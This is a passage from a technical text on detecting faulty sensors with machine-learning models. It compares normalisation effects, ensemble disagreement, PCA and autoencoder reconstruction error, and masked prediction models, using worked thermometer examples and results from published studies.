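A network can also lose the evidence of a fault in a channel it uses. Suppose a virtual sensor's only feature is the average of A and B. If A sticks at 20 °C while B correctly reads 24 °C, the feature is 22 °C, an ordinary value, and the estimate is 2 °C too low. The squared Mahalanobis distance of the raw pair is 21.05, far above the 99% limit of 9.21. The squared distance of the feature is 1.05, below the one-dimensional limit of 6.63. The fault shows in the difference between A and B, which the network doesn't need for its estimate and which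 averaging removes.

Some faults change the features but not the logits. *CORE* (2026) points out that logits capture only the part of the features that lines up with the classifier's weights. A fault that changes only the remaining part can't affect the softmax, ODIN or energy scores, but it can increase the feature distance.

### Outputs that settle near a constant

An input far from the training data may also produce a weak response throughout the network. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found, using eight data sets of images and text, that networks' predictions tended to approach the best constant prediction as inputs became less like the training data. This is the single answer that would minimise the training loss if the network had no input.

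Kang and colleagues explain this by how each layer multiplies its features by a weight matrix and adds fixed numbers called biases. Features from training inputs lie mostly in the directions that the weights pass on strongly. Features from unfamiliar inputs overlap less with those directions, so they shrink from layer to layer. By the final layer, the biases largely determine the output, and in the networks tested, the biases alone gave an output close to the best constant.

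Whether this produces an alarm depends on how engineers trained the network:

| Training loss | Best constant prediction | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, for classes | each class's share of the training data | usually low confidence |
| Squared error, for a quantity | the average training value | none |
| Gaussian likelihood, for a quantity and its uncertainty | the average value, with a wide spread | large predicted uncertainty |

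Training with squared error is the worst case for a monitor, because a virtual sensor that falls back on the average heart rate gives a plausible reading. Classifiers can have the same problem if the training classes are unbalanced. If 97% of the training windows are labelled "normal operation", the best constant prediction is "normal operation" with a probability of 0.97, and a monitor based on the softmax score raises no alarm.

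The feature distance can also fail to help. If the clean features are centred on zero, features that shrink towards zero move closer to the mean, so a one-sided test rates them as more normal.

Kang and colleagues also found exceptions. Impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. When they added it to photographs of faces, the output of a network that estimated age moved further from the constant prediction, and its features grew. They suggest that the network responded to the rough texture as it would to wrinkles. Impulse noise is the closest image equivalent of short faults, so spikes in sensor data may not produce the weak response either.

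Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that softmax outputs, normalisation layers and inputs with many dimensions make a network more likely to output a constant outside its training range, while a network with few inputs and an unbounded numerical output tends to continue in a straight line. For example, a network with the common ReLU activation that has learned x² between −3 and 3 follows roughly 6x − 9 beyond 3. At x = 20, the standardised value of a thermometer stuck at 60 °C, it would give about 111 instead of 400.

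Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middle value than a runaway one. A range test on the output can catch the latter.

It isn't clear which pattern is more common in sensor models. A window of 96 readings from 12 channels has 1,152 inputs, which is closer to a small photograph than to a single variable, but neither paper tested such windows. MuViS-C offers some indirect evidence. Its models sometimes did worse than a constant guess, which couldn't happen if their output had settled at the training mean.

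Both patterns concern inputs far from the training data, but a thermometer frozen at 18 °C may produce readings close enough to normal that the network responds as strongly as usual and gives a confident wrong answer.

### Normalisation that removes the fault

Many forecasting models apply the same per-window normalisation as some distance scores before the first layer:

x̃ = (x − μ_x)/σ_x,

where μ_x and σ_x are the window's mean and standard deviation. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, point out that this gives every window the same mean and standard deviation and discards its original level and scale. To avoid dividing by zero, some software adds a tiny constant to σ_x, as in the forecaster described in *AWEMixer* (2025). A constant window then becomes a row of zeros.

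The table applies this to six readings from thermometer A.

| Window | Readings in °C | What the network receives |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 17.8, 18.0, 18.9, 20.1, 21.2, 22.0 | −1.08, −0.97, −0.45, 0.25, 0.89, 1.35 |
| Every reading tripled | 53.4, 54.0, 56.7, 60.3, 63.6, 66.0 | −1.08, −0.97, −0.45, 0.25, 0.89, 1.35 |
| Stuck at 18 °C | 18.0 six times | 0 six times |
| Stuck at 60 °C | 60.0 six times | 0 six times |
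| Frozen from minute 3 | 17.8, then 18.0 five times | −2.04, then 0.41 five times |
| Short fault | 17.8, 18.0, 18.9, 35.1, 21.2, 22.0 | −0.67, −0.63, −0.50, 1.97, −0.15, −0.03 |

The network can't distinguish the tripled readings from healthy ones, so no score taken from it can either. It also receives the same row of zeros for a sensor stuck at 60 °C as for one stuck at 18 °C, although any range test would catch the first. That input may still be unusual enough to raise an alarm, unless the training data contained constant stretches.

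The spike was 7.55 training standard deviations above the mean, but the network receives a value of 1.97 because the spike inflates the window's standard deviation, which is used to scale it. As a result, no scaled value in a window of n readings can exceed (n − 1)/√n, however large the spike. That limit is 2.04 for six readings and 9.9 for a hundred.

Forecasters that use the reversible form of this method restore the original scale at the end:

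ŷ = σ_x f(x̃) + μ_x.

When a sensor is stuck, σ_x is zero, so the forecast equals the stuck value, μ_x, regardless of what the network has learned. A detector that compares forecasts with later readings therefore finds almost no difference while the sensor stays stuck.

Berthelier and colleagues found that normalising this way cut the squared error of forecasts by about 71% on average compared with no normalisation, while standardising with fixed training statistics cut it by 7%. They tested on electricity, solar, road-traffic and artificial data, with users and dates absent from training. On road traffic, but not on average, the fixed statistics gave the lower error. The software has to calculate μ_x and σ_x anyway, so it can pass them to a range test and a low-variance test before discarding them.

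### Disagreement between several networks

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, often networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. The members may disagree where the training data don't determine the answer, and the size of their disagreement can serve as a score.

For a continuous quantity, the usual measure is the standard deviation of the members' estimates, so this method also works for virtual sensors. For two classes, *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (2026) splits the entropy H of the average prediction p̄ into two parts:

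H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + D,

where p_m is the probability given by member m. The sum measures the members' average doubt, and D measures their disagreement. If two members both give 0.5, H is 0.69 and D is 0. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, H is still 0.69, but 0.64 of it comes from disagreement.

The members may also produce the same wrong estimate. Suppose two models estimate the room's temperature as a weighted average of sensors A and B, and A sticks at 20 °C while B correctly reads 24 °C. If one model gives A a weight of 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7, their estimates are 22.8 and 21.2 °C. The gap of 1.6 °C is about 4.5 times its usual size in clean data, so it reveals the fault. If both models weight the two sensors equally, they both estimate 22 °C, and the gap is zero even though the estimates are 2 °C too low.

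Ordinary training pushes members towards this kind of agreement. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) notes that the usual loss encourages each member to fit the training data in a similar way. Members that use the same gap-filling or normalisation software also all lose whatever information it removes. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, points out that disagreement is calculated without comparing new inputs with the training inputs, so engineers must test whether it rises on unfamiliar ones.

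Ensemble members disagree on unfamiliar inputs in some experiments but not in others. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), four networks trained independently on handwritten digits disagreed substantially on unfamiliar images, but four that shared most of their weights hardly disagreed. In an artificial test by Rocha and colleagues, ensembles were confidently wrong far from the training data.

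One remedy is to train an ensemble's members to disagree on unfamiliar, unlabelled examples while still fitting the clean data. For sensor models, injected faults could supply those examples. Another remedy is to give each member a different sensor, so that a fault in one sensor affects only some of the members.

### A comparison on industrial machines

In *Robust Distribution-Aware Ensemble Learning for Multi-Sensor Systems*, Goodarzi, Schauer and Schütze (2025) used separate networks for each sensor. They worked with five public data sets from industrial machines and materials, one of which supplied two tasks. The networks classified the condition of the equipment, such as the state of a valve.

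For each sensor, an automatic search trained 100 convolutional networks and kept the best five. The software joined the class probabilities from all the kept networks into one list, and the score was the distance from this list to the nearest one from the training data. For the hydraulic system, with 17 sensors and four classes, the list has 5 × 17 × 4 = 340 numbers. This score can detect an unusual combination of predictions across sensors even if the five networks for each sensor agree.

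Goodarzi and colleagues compared it with five scores from the single best network: maximum softmax, ODIN, energy, feature Mahalanobis distance and a histogram score. They also tried a method without a network, which computed the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each sensor's signal and measured the distance to the nearest training example.

The ensemble's average AUROC was about 90%. Its FPR95 was about 20%, meaning it missed about a fifth of the unfamiliar inputs when its threshold accepted 95% of clean ones. The table gives AUROC first and FPR95 second.

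| Task | What changed after training | Ensemble | Statistical moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromechanical axis | the device | 1.000, 0% | 0.823, 33% |
| Hydraulic accumulator | cooler performance | 1.000, 0% | 0.994, 0% |
| Hydraulic valve | cooler performance | 1.000, 0% | 1.000, 0% |
| Ultrasonic waves in a plate | position of the simulated damage | 0.757, 62% | 0.548, 90% |
| Paderborn bearings | operating conditions, such as speed and load | 0.920, 22% | 0.691, 100% |
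| Case Western bearings | motor load | 0.818, 45% | 0.792, 62% |

These were all changes of device, operating conditions or damage position, recorded with working sensors, so none was a sensor fault. Goodarzi and colleagues treated every such change as out-of-distribution and acknowledge that this may not represent the problem perfectly. A follow-up, *Practical Test-Time Domain Adaptation for Industrial Condition Monitoring by Leveraging Normal-Class Data* (Goodarzi and Schütze, 2025), used the same data sets and one more. It came slightly closer to a sensor fault by switching to a different pair of ultrasonic sensors on the plate, but those sensors also worked.

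A stuck sensor would be a different test because it would change at most 20 of the 340 numbers, whereas a weaker cooler probably affects temperatures throughout the hydraulic system. The stuck sensor would change none of the numbers if its five networks gave the same answers as before.

The statistical moments came second, with an average AUROC of 0.81 and an FPR95 of 47%. They matched the ensemble almost exactly on the hydraulic system without training any networks, but were close to chance on the ultrasonic data. The single-network scores had average AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.75, with FPR95 between 86% and 95%.

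Some of the single-network figures contradict each other. On the accumulator task, ODIN and energy both have an AUROC of 100% and an FPR95 of 100%, but a perfect AUROC implies an FPR95 of zero. Six of the 30 pairs are impossible in this way. Those scores may have ranked the inputs backwards, with the AUROC calculation then reversing the ranking. The ensemble's lead over single networks is therefore less certain than it appears from the averages.

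Disagreement accounts for only part of the lead. When Goodarzi and colleagues collected the other scores from all the networks and applied the same nearest-neighbour method, those scores improved notably too, so part of the gain seems to come from combining evidence from many sensors.

Gungor, Rios and colleagues (2025), in *TS-OOD*, found similar weaknesses in single networks on 13 time-series data sets, which included hand movements and road traffic. They trained each network on half the classes and tested whether the scores could pick out the other half, so this study didn't test sensor faults either. Most scores were unreliable, including several built on class outputs. Methods that modelled the features did better. One of these compressed the features of each class to a few dimensions and measured how much the compression lost. But in Goodarzi and colleagues' comparison, the feature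 Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average AUROC, so using features doesn't guarantee a better detector.

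## Reconstruction error

A detector can also apply the compression score from *TS-OOD* to the sensor readings. It compresses each input to a few numbers, rebuilds the input from them, and uses the difference between the original and the rebuilt version as its score. This works if the model rebuilds clean inputs well and faulty ones badly. It does rebuild many single-sensor faults badly, but a stuck signal can be easier to rebuild than a healthy one.

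### Principal components, step by step

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which clean data vary most and keeps only the first few. For thermometers A and B, with standardised readings a and b and a correlation of 0.9, a PCA detector works like this:

1. It finds the components. The first is (a + b)/√2, with a variance of 1.9, and the second is (a − b)/√2, with a variance of 0.1.
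2. It keeps the first and discards the second, which compresses each pair of readings to one number.
3. It rebuilds the pair from that number. Both rebuilt readings equal the average, (a + b)/2.
4. It measures the length of the residual, e = |a − b|/√2.
5. It sets a limit from clean data. The discarded component has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.316, so e exceeds 0.81 for 1% of clean pairs.

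With more sensors, the columns of a matrix P hold the kept components. The rebuilt input is x̂ = PPᵀx, and the usual score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖².

If A is stuck at 0 while B reads 2, the detector reconstructs both as 1. The error is √2 (1.41), about 4.5 times the normal residual deviation. In degrees, the alarm goes off when the thermometers differ by more than 2.3 °C, so it catches the thermometer that froze at 18 °C at minute 5, as the Mahalanobis distance did. For a sensor stuck at its mean, the reconstruction error catches 25% of readings, compared with 19% for the Mahalanobis distance, because it ignores the shared level, which allows a tighter limit on the difference.

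Ignoring the shared level also makes the detector miss faults that affect both thermometers equally. Suppose a shared electrical fault drives both thermometers to 10, which corresponds to 40 °C. The detector reconstructs both values as 10, so the error is zero, although the squared Mahalanobis distance is 105, above its limit of 9.21. The error is also zero if a data logger fails and software records 0 °C for both sensors.

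Engineers therefore often add a second score, Hotelling's T². *Enhanced Multiscale Principal Component Analysis for Improved Sensor Fault Detection and Isolation* describes the squared error as highly sensitive to changes in the correlations between sensors, while T² responds to abnormal variation within the kept components. Here T² = (a + b)²/3.8.

| Fault | a, b | Error e (limit 0.81) | T² (limit 6.63) |
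|---|---|---|---|
| A stuck at 20 °C, B correct at 24 °C | 0, 2 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Both driven to 40 °C | 10, 10 | 0 | 105 |
| Both frozen at 18 °C | −1, −1 | 0 | 1.05 |
| Both stuck at 20 °C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Multivariate Statistical Analysis for the Detection of Air Pollution Episodes* proves that at least one of the two scores is non-zero for any input other than the exact mean. But the last two faults in the table don't raise an alarm, because neither score exceeds its limit.

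Reconstruction error also depends on how many components are kept. *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors* notes that too few give an insufficient picture of the process, while too many give an overparametrised model. A common rule is to keep enough components to explain a fixed share of the variance. For the two thermometers, one component explains 95% of the variance. A 98% threshold would require both components, and the error would be zero for every input.

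### Autoencoders and their thresholds

An autoencoder is a neural network that does the same job and can also learn curved relationships. An encoder compresses a window to a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the window from the list. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the usual score for a window of m time steps:

score = (1/m) Σ ‖x(t) − x̂(t)‖².

For simulated jet engines, *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026) sets the limit at the mean error on healthy training data plus, for example, 2.5 standard deviations. About 0.6% of healthy windows would exceed that limit if errors followed a bell curve, but squared errors have a longer upper tail. For the two thermometers, 3.3% would exceed it, so a percentile of the clean errors is a safer limit.

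Averaging over a window can hide short faults. Suppose a window holds 100 readings from 14 channels, and the 1,400 clean residuals are independent with a variance of 1. One residual of 5 raises the mean squared error by 0.017, which is less than half the error's standard deviation across clean windows (0.038). The largest absolute residual is a much better score for this fault, because it exceeds 4.5 in only 1% of clean windows. Large spikes are easier to detect, and *Anomaly Detection for Electro-Hydrostatic Actuators using LSTM Autoencoder* (2026) shows examples in pressure and temperature signals that its autoencoder flagged correctly.

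Healthy but unfamiliar conditions can also cause large errors. In *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026), an LSTM autoencoder flagged 99.7% of the samples from faulty pumps. It also flagged about 5% of the healthy samples, partly because of harmless conditions absent from its training data.

### Finding the failed sensor

The errors in individual channels can help show which sensor failed. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* uses the total error to raise the alarm, then ranks the signals by their individual errors and looks up which part of the cooling system they belong to. Some channels are always harder to reconstruct than others, so *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) divides each channel's error by its 99.9th percentile on healthy data.

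With only two thermometers, the residuals can't show which one is faulty. If A is stuck at 0 and B reads 2, both residuals have a size of 1. A third thermometer, C, with the same correlations would make it possible to identify a single faulty sensor. If the readings are 3, 0 and 0, the detector rebuilds all three as 1, and the residuals are 2, −1 and −1. A has the largest residual, but the error has also spread to B and C, which both work. Engineers call this "smearing". If A and B fail together and the readings are 3, 3 and 0, the residuals are 1, 1 and −2, so C appears the most faulty even though it is the only sensor working.

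*PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (Cartocci, Costante and colleagues, 2022) studied smearing with 18 sensors on a light aircraft. The model kept 14 of 18 principal components, so on average only 4/18 (22%) of a fault in one sensor remained in that sensor's own residual. The model reconstructed the rest as if it were part of the true reading.

That share, c, differs between sensors and is small for sensors that the kept components follow closely. A fault in such a sensor can leave a larger residual in a healthy sensor than in the faulty one. Cartocci and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each squared residual by its sensor's c. If the fault is much larger than normal variation, the faulty sensor's corrected score is at least as large as any other sensor's.

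Constant offsets were added to the airspeed sensor's readings in four recorded flights, and each method was scored by how often it picked out that sensor from the 18 sensors. The last column shows results when the model also used readings from the previous second.

| Offset | Largest squared residual | Corrected for c | Corrected, with past readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 30% | 22% | 43% |
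| 2 m/s | 29% | 65% | 88% |
| 3 m/s | 34% | 90% | 97% |

The correction helped only with large enough faults, but accumulating evidence over time helped with smaller ones. At each sample, the software added 0.01 to the tally of the leading sensor, subtracted 0.005 from the others, and identified a sensor as faulty once its tally reached 0.2. Using T² with past readings, this raised the share of correct answers from about 67% to 94% for an offset of 0.75 m/s. Identifying the right sensor took about five seconds. These tests assumed that a separate detector had detected the fault without delay, and they didn't include stuck values.

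Smearing also affects neural networks. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) added a term to a recurrent network's training loss to reduce smearing, and its method identified the faulty sensor in 83% of single-fault tests.

In *Detect, Reject, Correct*, Lee, Tan and colleagues (2020) trained a model to rebuild a simulated robot's colour images, depth images and force readings from one shared list of numbers, and measured the error for each sensor separately. A fault in one input could raise the error in another, so they rejected the input whose error was the most standard deviations above its training average. The robot continued with the rest.

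The AUROC was 1.00 for corrupted depth images, 0.98 for colour images and 0.97 for forces. The force faults included both random noise and readings set to zero, so the force result doesn't show how well the method detects zeros alone. Lee and colleagues also chose their thresholds using corrupted examples, and they didn't test frozen images.

Rejecting a corrupted depth image raised the robot's success rate at inserting a peg from 0.7% to 82.0%. Rejecting corrupted force readings lowered it slightly, from 81.3% to 78.0%, perhaps because the robot hardly used force.

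### Why autoencoders can rebuild anomalies

The two thermometers at 40 °C illustrate a general weakness, which *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) traces from PCA to neural networks. PCA rebuilds x as PPᵀx, which equals x when x is a combination of the kept components, so the error is zero. Multiplying such an x by 10 or 1,000 moves it far from all clean data, but it is still a combination of the same components, so the error stays at zero. An autoencoder with only linear layers behaves the same way, because the best one keeps the same directions as PCA.

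Most modern autoencoders use the ReLU activation, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the network consists of linear pieces. Beyond the edge of the training data, there may be directions in which no unit switches on or off, so the last piece continues indefinitely. If the network reconstructs points at the edge well, it may also reconstruct points far outside the data well.

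Bouman and Heskes tested reconstruction error on small two-dimensional data sets, using autoencoders that compressed each point to one number. ReLU networks reconstructed some points well outside the training data almost perfectly, and better than many training points. Networks with the sigmoid activation, which levels off for large inputs, didn't do this. But when the data formed two separate clusters, both kinds of network had regions of low error between the clusters. If a dropout is filled with the mean, the filled-in value can fall in such a region, for example between a machine's idling and running temperatures.

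They also trained a convolutional autoencoder on handwritten 4s, 5s and 7s. They searched its compressed space for points with low reconstruction error and decoded one into an image. The image resembled none of the three digits, but its error was 0.014, compared with a minimum of 8.47 for the training images.

Bouman and Heskes searched for this image, so their experiment shows that such inputs exist but not how often a broken sensor would produce one. The regions depended on the digits and on the network's random starting weights. They sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A network that passes a test may therefore fail it after retraining.

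They recommend searching for such inputs before relying on an autoencoder. For sensors, engineers can start with the likely cases by setting each channel, and each group of channels that share a cable or power supply, to a range of stuck values and checking the reconstruction error.

### Flat signals

Reconstruction error can miss a sensor stuck at an ordinary value. The autoregressive signal used earlier gives an exact example for PCA on a single sensor. In windows of 50 readings, its first component is a broad, nearly flat hump. If the detector keeps only that component, the squared error of a healthy window averages 24.6. A constant window retains 98% of its squared size after compression, so if it lies c standard deviations from the mean, its squared error is only about 1.0c².

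Thermometer A stuck at 22 °C would therefore have about 1/24 of the average healthy error. Its error would reach that average only if it were stuck below about 10 °C or above 30 °C. A second limit for errors that are too low would catch the sensor stuck at 22 °C, but it could miss one stuck at 30 °C, as the two-sided density test could.

Experiments have found the same problem in autoencoders. *A Multi-Working States Sensor Anomaly Detection Method Using Deep Learning Algorithms* tested two autoencoders, LSTM-VAE and OmniAnomaly, on sensors that drifted or stalled. The autoencoders detected drift slightly better than the paper's own prediction method but did much worse on stalled sensors. Their reconstructed values followed the stalled readings, while the paper's predictions continued to differ from them.

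Adebayo (2025), in *The Blind Spot of BGP Anomaly Detection*, trained an LSTM autoencoder on normal internet routing messages and set the detection threshold at the 99th percentile of its errors on clean data. The autoencoder detected 98% of the windows in an artificial storm of messages but none during the 2005 Moscow blackout or the 2003 Slammer worm. Errors during those two events were close to zero, below the median for normal traffic. According to Adebayo, connections failed and messages stopped, and the model easily reconstructed the silence.

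Faults in the training data can have a similar effect. In *Autoencoder-Based Dempster-Shafer Decision-Making Framework for Intelligent Process Monitoring*, an autoencoder that had learned the fault patterns of a chemical process reconstructed them with errors below 0.3, while its errors for normal operation were mostly 1.0 to 1.5. The forward-filled gaps in the Beijing data could do the same.

These experiments show that autoencoders can miss stuck or silent signals, but the idea that flatness causes these misses is still an inference. A network that keeps too much information may copy almost any input, flat or not. Comparing its error on a constant window with its error on an unfamiliar but varied window would help separate the two explanations.

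The PCA calculation supports flatness as the cause only for a sensor on its own. If other channels keep moving, a stuck sensor can still break its relation to them and leave a large error, as A did when B rose to 2. Models trained to fill in masked sensors can't copy the channel they estimate, because they don't receive it as input.

### Shifted and erased readings

In *Machine Learning-Based Anomaly Detection of Correlated Sensor Data*, Baranwal, Das and colleagues (2025) compared PCA with an LSTM autoencoder on two kinds of fault. They took 2,000 readings from each of four neighbouring temperature sensors in a laboratory and altered the fourth sensor's readings from the 1,000th onwards. In one test they added a constant to these readings, and in the other they set a random share of them to zero, as software might after scattered dropouts.

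The main score used the distances between compressed versions of each of the four sensors' last 100 readings, instead of the reconstruction error. A faulty sensor's compressed version should move away from the other three.

| Change to the fourth sensor | PCA | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 added to each reading | clear response | little consistent response |
| 40 added to each reading | clear response | clear response |
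| 5% of readings set to zero | no clear response | clear response |
| 20% of readings set to zero | clear response | clear response |

Baranwal and colleagues' laboratory test suggests that the autoencoder is better than PCA at finding rare zeros, but their simulation gave the opposite result. In the simulation, they varied the share of abnormal readings from sensors with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. PCA detected the fault when 0.5% of readings were abnormal, while the autoencoder needed about 2.5%. The researchers judged the laboratory test from plots of the distances and the simulation from detection rates, with the autoencoder's reconstruction error as an additional signal, so the two results don't establish which method is more sensitive to erased readings.

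A third test added 10 to the fourth sensor's readings in alternate blocks of 1,000. The autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.86 and PCA 0.64. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of faults caught. PCA did worse than a detector that always raised an alarm, which would have scored 0.67 because half of the data were faulty. PCA was about 90 times faster than the autoencoder, taking 0.03 milliseconds per time step compared with 2.84.

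### Counting abnormal windows in a space launcher

Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) built a detector for the motors that control a space launcher's engine valves, described in *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*. So far they have tested it only in simulation. The detector receives 14 signals a thousand times a second, in overlapping windows of 100 readings, each starting 10 readings after the previous one. A convolutional autoencoder compresses each window to 16 numbers and rebuilds it, and the score is the mean absolute error between the original and rebuilt windows.

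Conformal calibration sets the limit on reconstruction error without assuming a shape for the error distribution. It sorts the errors of n calibration windows in ascending order and takes the one at position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. With 999 windows and α = 0.01, the limit is the 990th smallest error. The error of a new window from the same source then exceeds the limit with a probability of at most 1%.

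The guarantee requires windows that are independent or at least interchangeable. Basora and colleagues point out that theirs are not, since neighbouring windows share 90 of their 100 readings. They calibrated on both normal operation and known engine faults, because a separate classifier handles those faults. Including the faults probably raised the limit and made the detector less sensitive.

False alarms on individual windows add up over a whole valve movement. When a single abnormal window was enough to raise an alarm, the detector flagged 9 of 60 movements with a known combination of faults. Avoiding alarms on every known movement would have required a threshold of at least 2,107 abnormal windows, so Basora and colleagues chose to raise an alarm after more than 100.

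With that rule, the detector flagged every out-of-distribution movement and at most about 1% of the known ones. But the out-of-distribution cases were easy to detect, with errors so large that any α would have worked. The researchers had created them by adding 5 to each signal, reversing its sign in some cases and adding a slow trend in others. They warn that real cases may be harder to detect. None of the cases was a stuck sensor, a dropout or a spike.

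The counting rule also determines which short faults the system can find. At 100 windows a second, an alarm takes about a second even if every window is abnormal. A spike lasting one reading appears in only ten windows, so it can't trigger the alarm alone, however large it is. If 1% of healthy windows exceed the limit, a count that never resets will reach 100 and cause a false alarm after about 100 seconds of normal operation. Counting abnormal windows only within the last few seconds would avoid this, but catching a single spike would still require a separate rule.

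## Predicting a sensor from other sensors, actions and its own past

An autoencoder can copy a stuck value because it receives that value as input. A prediction detector avoids this by estimating each reading from other sensors, actions or the sensor's own past. Its score is the residual, the difference between the reading and the estimate, usually divided by the residual's standard deviation on clean data. The faults it catches depend on which of these inputs it uses.

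### Three sources for an estimate

We can predict a sensor's reading from its own past. In the earlier autoregressive example, the best estimate is 0.95 times the last reading, and the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.312. We can also predict the reading from a different sensor at the same moment. In the earlier thermometer example, the estimate of A is 0.9 times B, and the residual normally has a standard deviation of 0.436.

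The table shows the size of the residual from each estimate for the warming room, where sensor A was stuck at 18 °C from minute 3. Sizes are in normal residual deviations.

| Thermometer A | Estimated from | Minute 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | its last reading | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Frozen | its last reading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Healthy | B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
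| Frozen | B | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |

The frozen thermometer looks more normal than the healthy one when each is judged by its own past, because a reading that never changes is easy to predict. A sensor stuck c standard deviations from its mean has a residual of 0.16c, so an alarm set at 3 standard deviations would miss any stuck value up to about 57 °C. Predicting further ahead helps only a little, because the longest forecast is the training mean, which gives a residual of c.

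A sensor's own past is much more useful for short faults. A 4 °C spike adds 6.4 deviations to the residual, compared with 4.6 when the estimate comes from B. However, the spike is also the input for the next estimate, so the healthy reading after it gets a large residual too, about 6.1.

In a controlled system, the estimate can also come from the previous state and the action taken. Suppose a heater warms the room by 0.5 °C a minute and the normal residual deviation is 0.1 °C. If thermometer A is stuck at 18.0 °C while the heater runs, the estimate a minute later is 18.5 °C and the residual is 5 deviations, which reveals the fault without a second thermometer. If the heater is off and the room is steady, the residual is zero and this check misses the fault.

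### How far the other sensor has to move

Suppose A is stuck at 0, its training mean, while B reads 2. The estimate of A is 0.9 × 2, or 1.8, so A is off by 1.8/0.436, or about 4.1, residual standard deviations. With a threshold of 3, the alarm goes off only when B is more than 3 × 0.436/0.9, or about 1.45, from its mean. This happens in about 15% of readings, when the room is at least 2.9 °C warmer or colder than average.

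This alarm limit gives false alarms in 0.27% of healthy readings. At the 1% false-alarm rate used for the earlier detectors, the detected share rises to 21%, between those of the Mahalanobis distance (19%) and the reconstruction error (25%). The strength of the relation between the sensors affects detection far more than the choice among these scores.

| Correlation of A and B | Normal residual deviation | Distance of B from its mean needed for an alarm | Share of readings |
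|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.714 | 3.06 | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 1.45 | 15% |
| 0.95 | 0.312 | 0.99 | 32% |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | 0.43 | 67% |

Room temperature changes slowly, so the readings that reveal the fault come in long runs separated by long gaps. A model that also uses the past readings of both thermometers can shorten these gaps by comparing changes instead of levels. Suppose both thermometers follow the autoregressive model and their random changes have a correlation of 0.9. If A is stuck at its mean, the residual still exceeds 3 standard deviations in about 15% of readings, but these are now the readings where B's random change is large. The random changes are independent from minute to minute, so the detector catches about 80% of such faults within ten readings.

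That alarm is brief, though. If B settles at 2, the residual falls to 0.7 deviations, whereas it would stay at 4.1 if the estimate used B alone.

### Masked models

With dozens of sensors, engineers would need a separate model to predict each one. Fu and Yan (2024), in *One Masked Model is All You Need for Sensor Fault Detection*, trained a single network to do this for any sensor. Each training step works as follows:

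1. The software takes a window of readings from all n sensors.
2. It picks up to a fifth of the sensors at random and hides their readings throughout the window. It usually puts random values from each sensor's range in their place, because zero can be a real reading.
3. The network estimates the hidden readings from the other sensors.
4. The software adjusts the network using only its errors on the hidden sensors.

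In operation, the software hides each sensor in turn, which takes one pass through the network per sensor. If a sensor's residual exceeds its limit, the software flags that sensor and replaces its readings with the network's estimates.

Fu and Yan compared this method with an autoencoder and with a forecaster that predicted all sensors from past readings. They used data from an industrial test bed with 59 measurements. They added a constant offset to one pressure sensor in one test and to one temperature sensor in another. The table gives the AUROC.

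| Offset | Masked model | Forecaster | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 bar | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 1 °C | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

On the temperature sensor, the forecaster's AUROC for the 1 °C offset was 0.23, so residuals were usually smaller with the fault than without it. This may be because the forecaster received the shifted readings as input and shifted its forecasts to match. The paper suggests that the forecaster did badly because the offset was small, but 1 °C was about half of that sensor's range, and an undetectable offset would give an AUROC near 0.5.

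Fu and Yan also tested 12 sensors that help estimate the bending of wind-turbine blades. Offset faults raised the squared error of the bending estimates by 349% to 1,099%. With the masked model's corrections, the increase was 6% to 20%. They tested offsets, drift and noise, but no stuck values, dropouts or spikes.

Tureis, the smart-home system from Borhani and colleagues, uses a small transformer trained in a similar way, and its tests included those faults. It summarises each minute of a sensor's data in a few bits. A motion detector or door contact gets two bits for its level of activity. A numeric sensor gets two bits for the number of readings, one bit for unusually high variation and one bit for an unusually large step.

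The transformer receives five minutes of data at a time and estimates each sensor's bits from the rest. The software smooths each sensor's residual over time and raises an alarm when the smoothed value exceeds the largest unsmoothed residual from 100 hours of clean data. From then on, it hides the flagged sensor from the transformer so that bad data can't disturb the estimates for the other sensors. A false alarm therefore removes a healthy sensor from the input.

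Borhani and colleagues injected faults into recordings from five homes with one to nine residents. When one sensor was faulty, their method identified it with an average F1 score 7.6% higher than the best of three earlier methods. With up to five faulty sensors, its average score was 17.6% higher than the better of two earlier methods.

Tureis found every drift and strong-noise fault. It did less well on single bad readings, on silent sensors and on stuck values within the normal range, and worst on spikes. Its design helps to explain these gaps:

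- The bits leave out the level of a reading. After the first jump, a thermometer stuck at 60 °C produces the same bits as one stuck at 18 °C.
- A dead motion detector produces the same bits as a working one in an empty room.
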